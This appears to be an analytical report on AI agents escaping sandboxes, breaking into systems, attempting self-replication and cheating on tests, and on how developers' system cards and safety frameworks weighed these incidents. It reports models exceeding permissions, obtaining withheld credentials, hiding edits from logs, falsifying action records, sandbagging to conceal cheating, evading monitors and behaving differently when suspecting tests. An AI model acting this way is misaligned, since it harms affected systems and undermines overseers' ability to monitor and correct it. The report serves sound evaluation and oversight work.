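An agent that can reuse an old loophole on request has the skill to exploit that loophole. The larger worry is that it might escape a more secure sandbox, break into a defended system, or keep copies of itself running where nobody can shut them down. The three views differ mainly over how much evidence a shortcut provides of those abilities.

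### Why the difficulty of the barrier matters most

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could escape from a well-built sandbox, and then the model gets out of a test environment. The evaluator judges that a model with the ability would have got out half the time. The new estimate depends on how often a model without the ability would have got out too. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

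If the environment was leaky, a model without the ability might have managed it 40% of the time, and the estimate barely moves:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 24%

If the environment was so well sealed that such a model would have managed it only 2% of the time, the estimate more than quadruples:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 86%

The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 for the leaky environment and 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25 for the sealed one. The model did the same thing in both environments, and the evaluator started with the same opinion of it, so the incidents differ as evidence only because one barrier was harder to get past.

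Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's models, which exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, with Anthropic's, which already had a connection. According to Anthropic, all four of its incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner. Almost any model that tried to go online in those evaluations would have succeeded, so the incidents are very weak evidence of an ability to escape, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

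For OpenAI's agents the ratio is well above 1, but its exact size is unknown because nobody has published how often a weaker model would have found the same flaws. An evaluator could estimate that rate by running older models in a sealed copy of the environment.

Many weak incidents add up to strong evidence only if the environments leaked in unrelated ways. In that case, ten escapes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, would multiply the odds by about 9 and raise the estimate from 20% to about 70%. If the environments all had the same open connection, a model that lacked the ability but got through once would get through every time, so ten escapes would be little stronger evidence than one.

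### Sandbox escape

An agent that leaves its sandbox to look for answers shows that it can find a weak point in the boundary and use it. OpenAI's agents did this in July, and did it again after the company rebuilt the software service they had used. Planned tests suggest a more limited ability, since the models in Marchand and colleagues' original study never completed the two hardest levels.

Neither kind of evidence covers leaving unnoticed, which matters because most test environments let an agent fail as often as it likes. Suppose each attempt on a boundary has a 5% chance of success. An agent with 60 free attempts gets out about 95% of the time. Now suppose that each failed attempt has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the run. The chance of getting out before the alarm is then at most

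0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 34%

however many attempts the agent can afford. If half of the failures set off the alarm, the chance drops below 10%. An agent could therefore be very good at wearing down an unwatched boundary and poor at crossing a watched one.

METR found a similar contrast when it tested the internal models of four AI companies early in 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse on challenges that required stealth, strategic judgment or an understanding of an adversary.

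An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. One of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert in June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. Agents may also be getting harder to watch. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties of AI systems that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Security bypass

Of the three capabilities, circumventions give the most direct evidence about security bypass, because defeating a login to reach a test's answers takes the same skill as defeating it to steal data. The amount of skill depends on the method, since an agent can find a working password in a public file just by searching, while finding a flaw unknown to the system's owner takes a skill that professional attackers are paid for.

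A circumvention doesn't test whether the agent could break into a particular target. An agent looking for a shortcut can use any opening it finds, as Anthropic's internal research model did, but an agent ordered to attack a particular bank has to beat that bank's defences, however good they are. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* warns that nobody knows what would happen if a group like July's attacked a bank, a hospital or a government agency, some of which may be easier to break into than Hugging Face.

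Evaluators had already measured considerable hacking skill in AI models before the summer's break-ins, so people who had followed those results had less to learn from the break-ins. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) records that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require over ten years of experience. The length of task that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

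After the summer, the AI Security Institute also built a planned test of models' tendency to carry out unsanctioned attacks. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations in which language models simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach a real system. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. But the simulating model's output determined whether an attack worked, so the results are good evidence of what Astra attempts and poor evidence of whether it would succeed against real systems.

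The incidents also interrupted the tests that would measure success. The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations after its own agents approached real people. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Agents now have less internet access during tests. This is safer, but an attacker's agent would have no such limits, so the new scores may understate what it could do.

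### The stages of replication

To replicate, an agent has to obtain computing power, move the model's weights there and start them up, keep running when machines fail or people try to shut it down, and pay for all this unless it steals what it needs.

In some circumventions, agents have obtained computing power. In July, agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a much milder case. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, for a task, but the account it was given had no credit left. It searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. It went outside its instructions to get computing power, but only from someone who was giving it away.

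While circumventing tests, agents have also copied private code and data out of a company. A leading model's weights are harder to take. Wiblin reports that at Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access to them.

Incidents during tests provide the least evidence about whether an agent could keep itself running and pay for it, because the evaluator supplies the machines and the budget. The few examples of agents trying to raise money are unimpressive. Claude Mythos 5 tried to raise the money for a phone number and ended up doing without one. In an experiment that Wiblin describes, Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs.

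UK AISI has tested these stages separately since 2025 with a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 families. *RepliBench*, the paper that introduced it, found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating. The models could rent cloud computers and copy out weights with only simple protection, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require and to set up agents that would keep running.

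On 11 of the 20 families, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The table lists the best scores the AI Security Institute reported for the third quarter of 2025, alongside what an agent's circumvention of a test can reveal.

| Stage | What a circumvention can show | Best score in simplified tests |
|---|---|---|
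| Obtaining computing power | Control of machines outside the agent's permissions | 84% |
| Moving the weights | Copying data out of a protected system | 80% for obtaining them, 46% for setting up a copy |
| Staying in operation | Very little, because the evaluator keeps the agent running | 70% |
| Paying for it | Very little, because the evaluator pays | No separate score |

Suppose that one model had all four of the best scores, that each score was its chance of completing that step, and that the steps were independent. Its chance of completing the whole chain would be

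0.84 × 0.80 × 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 22%

If the model became perfect at obtaining computing power, the chance would rise only to about 26%. If it stayed in operation 5% of the time instead of 70%, the chance would fall below 2%, even if nothing else changed. An agent taking over a computing cluster is alarming, but it is evidence about obtaining computing power, a stage at which models already scored well.

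The real chance could be far from 22%, because the tasks are simplified versions of what an agent would face outside the laboratory and the scores are more than a year old. The AI Security Institute uses the benchmark mainly to argue that a model that can't do all of the component tasks probably can't replicate. It does not claim that a model that can do them all could combine them. Unlike with a break-in, failure on this benchmark is therefore more informative than success, provided that the agent was really trying.

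### Why METR once thought replication unlikely

METR made a different argument for reassurance in late 2025, based on time horizons. It defined rogue replication as an AI system's ability to acquire and keep the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to evade any attempt to shut it down. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Its deliberately aggressive projection of the trend put models at no more than about 13.5 hours by April 2026.

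METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for catastrophic risk from replication. A model with a shorter horizon would fail more than half the time at tasks such as setting up a language-model service that survives hardware failures, which a replicating model would need to stay running. METR also expected agents to do worse in the real world than on benchmarks, particularly when people were trying to detect them. At the time, agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

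Cheating has since undermined the first part of this argument. When METR counted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success, the model's estimated time horizon rose only to 3 hours 50 minutes, well below the 20-hour line. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, counting cheating as success raised the estimate from about 11 hours to more than 270, so the model could fall on either side of that line. This doesn't show that Sol can replicate, but METR's old test can no longer rule it out. The point about hostile conditions still stands because it doesn't depend on time horizons.

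### Tests that join the stages together

Two tests in 2026 covered several stages at once. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, a single prompt told the agent to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there, and no human intervened after that. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The experiments did not test payment or the copy's survival. The targets were deliberately vulnerable, and Live in the Future reports the objection that organisations protect machines with expensive AI chips more aggressively than any others.

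An agent may not need expensive chips to replicate. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to find out whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. This would remove two of the hardest requirements, because anyone can download the weights of such models and the devices' owners pay for the electricity. Nobody would have a central switch to turn the copies off. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and that the model ran, but slowly.

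In a separate experiment, Anthropic simulated a network of eight such devices, placed an agent on one of them, and told it to spread to the rest and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete every step. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

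This is the clearest demonstration so far that a model can succeed at individual stages and still fail to complete the whole chain. Only one model finished the chain, and it was too large to run on cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think working replicators may be possible soon after.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed. According to Nolan, he pointed out that their software launched the agents, that they explicitly told the agents to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These points are fair, so the experiment provides no evidence about security bypass or about whether a model would spread unasked. But other tests cover breaking in, and evaluators have to tell agents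 to spread if they want to measure capability rather than propensity. Kurtzer also complained that the experiment failed to demonstrate its headline claim. He is right about small models, as Anthropic itself acknowledged.

Small models got better at the set-up task when earlier copies left notes for later ones. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time, and the best of the later generations succeeded 84% of the time. OpenAI's agents also left notes for one another in the July attack. Their improvised message board may therefore be stronger evidence about replication than it looks, because leaving notes would help a population of copies survive the mistakes of individual copies.

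### METR's Frontier Risk Report

An agent inside an AI company needs to acquire less than one loose on the internet, because it already has machines and credentials and someone else keeps its model running. METR examined this easier case in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored agents. METR judged whether those agents had the means, motive and opportunity in February and March to start a rogue deployment, and how well such a deployment would withstand attempts to find or stop it.

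The companies could not veto the report, but each could remove its own private information or withdraw without public notice. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions: 18 from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two that companies shared anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in five the deception could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

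METR's grading took into account how hard the agent's actions would have been for a human, which is close to measuring how difficult the barrier was. The number of incidents is much less useful. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, probably in part because Anthropic publishes so much about its models' misbehaviour. METR also can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

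Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR treats its figure as a minimum and used the cheating mainly as evidence of motive. An agent that will break rules to finish a task might also take computing power that would help it finish, and Wiblin considers this the main reason an agent in 2026 would start a rogue deployment.

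To judge whether AI agents had the means to go rogue, METR used benchmarks, open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's own infrastructure, and the work of David Rein, a researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue Claude. Rein got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But he also compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models could barely tell them apart. He estimated that the company would catch a rogue Claude within days, or weeks at most.

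METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. Wiblin attributes the difference to how agents improve, which is best when they can make many small attempts and see immediately whether each one worked. Looking for a way around a test is often work of that kind. An agent hiding from investigators may get no clear sign that it has made a mistake until they find it.

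### How far July changed that conclusion

The events of July make it hard to doubt that agents can start something like a small rogue deployment. About 1,200 of them communicated for days about a project of their own, and nobody at OpenAI understood what was happening. This differed somewhat from what METR had described, because OpenAI had launched the agents and was paying for their runs. But it took far more coordination than a handful of hidden agents would need.

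The events are much weaker evidence that agents could make a deployment robust, because agents without that ability might well have done the same things. The agents involved didn't have to find machines to run on, and OpenAI had left its chain-of-thought monitors off. Wijk and colleagues found that by the morning of July 12 many runs had finished, including those of all the central coordinators they had identified. This, together with the lack of useful results, caused activity against Hugging Face to drop sharply.

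The agents showed some signs of progress towards robustness. They built automatic tools that warned the group when their environments were being reset, and effective tools for falsifying the record of their actions as they worked. None of METR's 44 incidents had involved effective tampering with logs. But by July 13 the agents had found no way to alter existing records. They also took little interest in disguising their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR had described this kind of strategic mistake in May.

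Later agents also reused what the group had left behind, so its work outlasted its members. Defenders therefore have a reason to clear out old files as well as stop the agents. This reuse still falls far short of a deployment that survives while people are trying to shut it down.

Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Platformer, forecasts that agents will probably be capable of a covert and persistent rogue deployment within six months. This forecast depends mostly on how fast Cotra expects capabilities to advance. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. To test the forecast, evaluators could give a group of agents a shared message board and orders to stay hidden, then have a security team try to find them and shut them down.

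## How system cards have recorded unplanned demonstrations

Developers describe a model's tests and risks at release in a system card, which is also the usual place to report behavior during testing that nobody planned to measure. Recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic have one part on dangerous capabilities, which can lead to a formal rating, and another on alignment. An agent that gets past a barrier unasked has shown both a skill and a tendency to use it, so its developer could reasonably report the case in either part. The two companies have made different choices, and they have rarely let such a case affect a capability rating.

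### OpenAI's o1 and the broken test

OpenAI's system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, published in September 2024, contains an early example. OpenAI gave these models more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges. In one of them, the system that o1-preview had to attack failed to start because of a bug in the test infrastructure. The model looked for the cause and found that a misconfiguration had given it access to the test's controls. It briefly tried to repair the broken challenge. When that failed, it used the controls to start a modified copy of the challenge, which gave it the flag.

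OpenAI had asked only for the flag, so the model came up with the route itself. The company called the behaviour "benign" and compared it to a systems administrator's troubleshooting. It also said the behaviour showed key elements of power seeking and of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same things, such as computing resources, because these help with almost any goal. The model couldn't reach its goal by the intended route, so it gathered more resources and used those.

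The account appears among the capability evaluations, just after the cybersecurity scores, but it had no visible effect on the rating. OpenAI rated both models Low for cybersecurity, the lowest of its four levels at the time, because neither was good enough at exploiting real-world vulnerabilities. The final version of o1-preview that OpenAI tested solved 43% of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 7.3% of the professional ones, with 12 attempts at each challenge.

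The incident gave OpenAI little reason to rate the model higher. Nothing blocked o1-preview's access to the controls, so a much weaker hacker could have used them too. OpenAI also points out that it did not rely on that boundary for security. The incident was better evidence of planning, since the model had to notice that its first approach could not work and find another. OpenAI wrote that weak planning and backtracking had limited AI in offensive cybersecurity, and that it was building harder tests of long-range planning.

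A footnote in the same card makes the incident harder to separate from the scores. Most of the two models' solutions were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one challenge, the organisers had expected competitors to need an advanced technique, but a simple one worked. OpenAI counted these solutions as successes, which seems right, because the models still had to break into the intended system.

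OpenAI's card for the finished o1 model, published in December 2024, reports that the company did not see this reward hacking again on its cybersecurity tasks. That is evidence about the model only if the tasks still contained a similar weakness it could find.

### The escape that Mythos Preview was told to attempt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, has a much fuller record of this kind of behaviour. Anthropic gave access to the model only to a limited set of partners, to use in defending important software. This was the first system card it had published for a model without a general release.

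The most striking case came from a behavioural test in which another AI model played the user. The simulated user gave an early version of Mythos Preview a secured computer and told it to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. Mythos Preview devised a multi-step attack, which Anthropic calls moderately sophisticated, and reached the open internet from a system that should have connected to only a few services. The researcher found out from an unexpected email.

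The model was following an instruction, so its escape is evidence of capability but almost none of propensity. Anthropic accordingly wrote that it demonstrated "a potentially dangerous capability for circumventing our safeguards". But the computer was separate from the more heavily guarded system that ran the model and held its weights. The model did not show that it could reach those weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems, so this sandbox escape was not a step towards replication.

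In planned tests described in the card's cybersecurity chapter, an outside group found an early version of the model highly capable of leaving a sandbox through known weaknesses or configuration mistakes. The model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The group's results were still improving when the model reached its token limit, so a higher limit might have changed them. As they stand, they suggest that Mythos Preview could leave a flawed sandbox but probably not a sound one. The requested escape can plausibly be read the same way.

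### What it did without being asked

The model then went beyond its instructions and posted details of its attack on several websites that were hard to find but technically public. Anthropic describes this as an unrequested effort to demonstrate the model's success. Posting took no special skill once the model was on the internet, so this part of the episode is evidence about the model's judgement. The posts could also have done harm by helping someone else attack a similar system.

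Anthropic also found that the model made escape attempts during training that nobody had asked for. It used an automated review to look at several hundred thousand records from the training process. In about 0.05% of all training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would shortcut its task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of all episodes.

These figures are more useful than most published incident counts because they include the failures. They give the model's rate of success when it tried:

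0.01% ÷ 0.05% = 20%

Both figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 33%. Anthropic notes that attempts were rare even where they could have worked and would have helped. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the internet only to complete its task.

The method was the same as in the requested escape. The model had found it with no one suggesting it, which weakens the objection that its success in that test depended partly on the instruction. But a model in training is rewarded for completing tasks, and some of the successful shortcuts may have earned a reward. The version that escaped on request may therefore have been repeating something it had practised. That would still be a real ability, but a narrower one than finding a new way out of an unfamiliar sandbox.

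The barriers included more than network restrictions. In about 0.2% of training episodes, the review flagged the model for increasing its own access after it was blocked, for instance by recovering information deliberately hidden from it. Models sometimes did this even when told not to.

Similar incidents occurred when Anthropic's staff began using early versions for their own work, and the company counted a few dozen significant ones. In several, the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it, including some for messaging and code storage. In another, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept its edits out of the record of changes. Such concealment appeared in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Attempts to get round restrictions were more common, but occurred in less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. These attempts were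 never subtle and often failed.

### Why the incidents did not change a capability rating

Anthropic reported all of this under alignment. It did not use the incidents in the card's formal decisions about capability, which concern chemical and biological weapons and the automation of research. It did judge the overall risk from misaligned models to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

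Anthropic restricted access to the model for a different reason. In testing, Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help. Anthropic says its safety framework did not require the restriction. The most visible consequence of the model's hacking skill therefore came from tests designed to find that skill, and no capability threshold triggered it.

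Anthropic, however, explained the incidents largely in terms of capability. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. To reconcile these claims, it compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. The model misbehaved less often than its predecessors, but it was capable of more when it did, and staff had trusted it with more.

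On this account, reporting the incidents under alignment is defensible as long as the alignment assessment considers the model's skill. Anthropic tries to do this. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the card, has a section on relevant capabilities such as opaque reasoning and keeping secrets. The card includes planned tests of whether the model could carry out a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing. In the most realistic version of one such test, the model succeeded about 4–5% of the time, more often than any earlier Claude model.

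The planned tests gave poor warning of the incidents. Before letting staff use the model widely as an agent, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while a team checked its alignment. The team recommended going ahead, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. Its automated tester could not easily simulate very long working sessions, rare behaviour takes many runs to find, and the short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant problems.

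In the card, Anthropic used unplanned demonstrations of inability as evidence about capability, but put unplanned demonstrations of ability, from the same internal use, in the alignment chapter. Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview could dramatically speed up AI research. The automated tests could no longer rule this out because the model had already passed most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model. It illustrated its decision with examples of failures from internal reports. In one of them, the model repeated identical code about 160 times to try to get a lucky measurement.

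Mythos Preview also cheated in capability tests. In one forecasting task, it found the data that the scorer would use and trained its own forecasting program on that data. Anthropic excluded such runs from the final scores. A sample of 1,000 records from dangerous-capability tests included a case in which the model had used administrator access to find the correct answers. It considered submitting an answer with almost no error, reasoned that this might look suspicious, and submitted a less accurate one that was still far better than the task required.

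Anthropic discusses the case as possible sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, although the model's stated aim was to hide its cheating, not its ability. The model had also seen a comment in the task's source code, in which the task's author had foreseen that a model might use this route and called it an "interesting capability to observe". The model took the comment as a possible sign that the route was allowed. The task's author therefore regarded the circumvention as a capability, while the people calculating the score treated it as an invalid result and Anthropic treated it in the published card as a question of honesty.

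### GPT-5.6 Sol's rating and the July attack

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. OpenAI says that in testing Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of attacks but could not carry out an autonomous attack from start to finish against a hardened target. The card is dated July 9, and agents began breaking into Hugging Face on July 11.

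The research model carried out most of the attack, so the attack does not directly refute that statement. But it shows how much a rating can depend on test conditions. OpenAI had described what Sol could do in its cybersecurity tests, while Sol agents were helping a more persistent model do something those tests had not covered.

OpenAI reported Sol's tendencies separately. In coding tasks, the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take or attempt actions beyond what the user wanted, though the rates were low. In the card, as quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". According to Transformer, many of OpenAI's observations came from deployment simulation, in which the company has the new model continue real past conversations.

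This is a good way to estimate what a model will do in ordinary use, because the conversations are real. It is much less likely to reveal what happened in July, because few users create those conditions. METR (2026), the independent evaluator, also found no reason for a higher rating. It judged that the model did not reach Critical for AI self-improvement, though Sol's cheating had made METR's main measurement unreliable.

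After the attack, OpenAI kept the same rating, again treating Sol as High in cybersecurity in the card for the updated version it released for ChatGPT in August. Keeping the rating is reasonable if the research model supplied most of the skill in the attack. OpenAI also revised the original card on August 3 to add a test of how well GPT-5.6 models resist malicious instructions, but it did not change the statement about hardened targets.

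Some incidents became public through channels other than system cards. In a post on tests by outside evaluators, OpenAI reported that Irregular had notified it on July 29 of an incident involving its models. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them a connection. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real web domain. The same two faults led Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a real company, which strengthens the case that this incident is better evidence about the tests than about differences between the two developers' models.

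### What Astra's Critical rating rested on

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, bases the rating on benchmarks and expert assessments. OpenAI cited the same kinds of evidence in August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face six weeks before the rating, but its published reasons do not include the attack, and *Path to Astra* states that Astra was not involved in it.

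Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build working attacks from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this version too, while using far less computing effort. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath.

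The rating therefore rests on planned tests, including a direct demonstration of sandbox escape, but one part of the evidence was unplanned. While working on the 20 known vulnerabilities, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI reported this as further evidence of capability. This would have been a failure under ExploitGym's rules, but OpenAI was right to count it as evidence because the Critical level concerns finding and using unknown flaws.

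Astra is largely separate from the July events, but Axios reports that the internal model that regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems on July 19 came from the same family. *Path to Astra* does not mention this. The incident would have added little to the case for a Critical rating, because the model relied on material earlier agents had left behind, which takes much less skill than breaking through a hardened browser.

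The attack had more effect on how OpenAI trained and guarded Astra. The company paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent.

OpenAI also based a new planned test on the attack. It placed tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, Sol went for those targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it solved some of the tasks honestly.

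This is good evidence that the two models differ, but weaker evidence that Astra is safe, since a model that rarely attacks can also have a clean record. On September 9, OpenAI updated the card to explain how the test relates to the model's training and to warn that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol did, which supports the warning.

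The Astra card reports that the model could underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing when OpenAI told it to. This would weaken a future Low or High rating that depended on a similar model's failures, and it makes unplanned successes more valuable as a check. It does not weaken the Critical rating, because a model can't fake a working attack on a hardened browser.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

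Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. That assessment did not predict the recklessness that Mythos 5 showed in Anthropic's and UK AISI's cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic later assessed the models' actions in its incidents as misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given. That is somewhat reassuring about the models' motives, but it doesn't change which capabilities they demonstrated.

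The incidents did affect the next system card. In its summary for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes one assessment to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. It measures the new models' hacking skill separately, with planned tests that include ExploitGym.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, when tested in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

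A loss of skill is very unlikely to explain the fall, because the weakened sandbox was easy to escape and Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws. The fall must be mainly in propensity. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same, 3.3%, which suggests that Anthropic changed something in how it trained both models.

Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic admits makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a test by the AI Security Institute, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. For comparison, Anthropic had found internal signs of such suspicion in about 29% of Mythos Preview's main behavioural tests, though it measured this differently.

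To see how much this could matter, suppose that Mythos 5.2 was equally suspicious in Anthropic's sandbox test, and that suspicion always made it behave well. All of its misbehaviour would then have come from the 4% of scenarios in which it suspected nothing, and its rate in those would be

3.1% ÷ 4% ≈ 78%

At the other extreme, suspicion might make the model behave worse, because it thinks its actions will have no real consequences. Two newer Claude models took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated hacking challenge only after stating that the environment was simulated. If Mythos 5.2 behaved the same way, all the misbehaviour could have come from the 96% of scenarios where it was suspicious, and the rate without suspicion could be zero. If suspicion made no difference, the rate is 3.1% with or without it.

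These figures are limits, not forecasts, and the 96% comes from a different test. But they show that the rate outside the laboratory can remain very uncertain even if the fall from 39% to 3.1% is real. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, it described the overall risk from misaligned models as very low. It later rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, so its language has not become more confident as test results have improved.

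### Where practice is inconsistent

The table lists the main unplanned demonstrations, along with the one escape that a test requested.

| Case | Did anyone ask for it? | Where the developer reported it | Effect on a capability rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview took control of a broken test | No | Capability | None (Low) |
| Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox | Yes | Alignment | None |
| Mythos Preview posted details of its escape | No | Alignment | None |
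| Mythos Preview got round network restrictions in training | No | Alignment | None |
| Mythos Preview cheated in research tests | No | Capability and alignment | None (runs excluded) |
| Sol and a research model attacked Hugging Face | No | Separate incident reports | None (Sol stayed at High) |
| Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a test | Partly: it was told to hack a fictional target | Separate incident review, reflected in a later card | None, but more uncertainty in one assessment |
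| Astra used two unknown flaws in a test of known ones | Partly: it was told to build attacks | Capability | Counted towards Critical |

Only the last case counted towards a higher rating, and the planned tests also supported that rating. It is hard to find a principle that explains how all the other cases were treated. Whether anyone had asked for the behaviour does not explain it, because Anthropic put a requested escape under alignment and OpenAI put an unrequested one under capability. The difficulty of the barrier would be a better principle and would justify ignoring the o1 case, but it would also have required Anthropic to say how hard Mythos Preview's sandbox was to escape in the card's assessment of hacking skill.

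The cards' treatment of early versions of a model is also better suited to assessing alignment than capability. Anthropic stresses that the worst incidents involved early versions of Mythos Preview, and that later training greatly improved its behaviour. That is relevant to how often the released version will misbehave, but it is no reason to think that version has lost the ability to escape.

Rates are also hard to compare. For Mythos Preview alone, Anthropic counts some behaviour per training episode, some per response and some per interaction. A long session can contain hundreds of responses, so a rate of 0.01% per response could mean that a few sessions in every hundred include an attempt. A reader who compared that 0.01% with the 0.05% of training episodes would probably misjudge which behaviour was more common.

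The largest gap exists because system cards accompany releases, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack. The public has detailed cards for Sol, which played a small part in the attack, and for Astra, which played none, but it knows about the research model's abilities only from reports on the attack.

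## What the developers' safety frameworks count as evidence

A system card rates a model against thresholds set in a separate document, the developer's safety framework. How much an incident can affect that rating depends on what the framework counts as evidence. If it counts only scores on planned tests, nothing that agents did in July 2026 could have changed a model's rating.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a rule that strict. Both can consider an incident when they judge what a model can do, but neither has promised to reassess a model simply because an incident occurred.

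### Thresholds for hacking, replication and loss of control

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI still used the framework's cybersecurity threshold to rate Astra. The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

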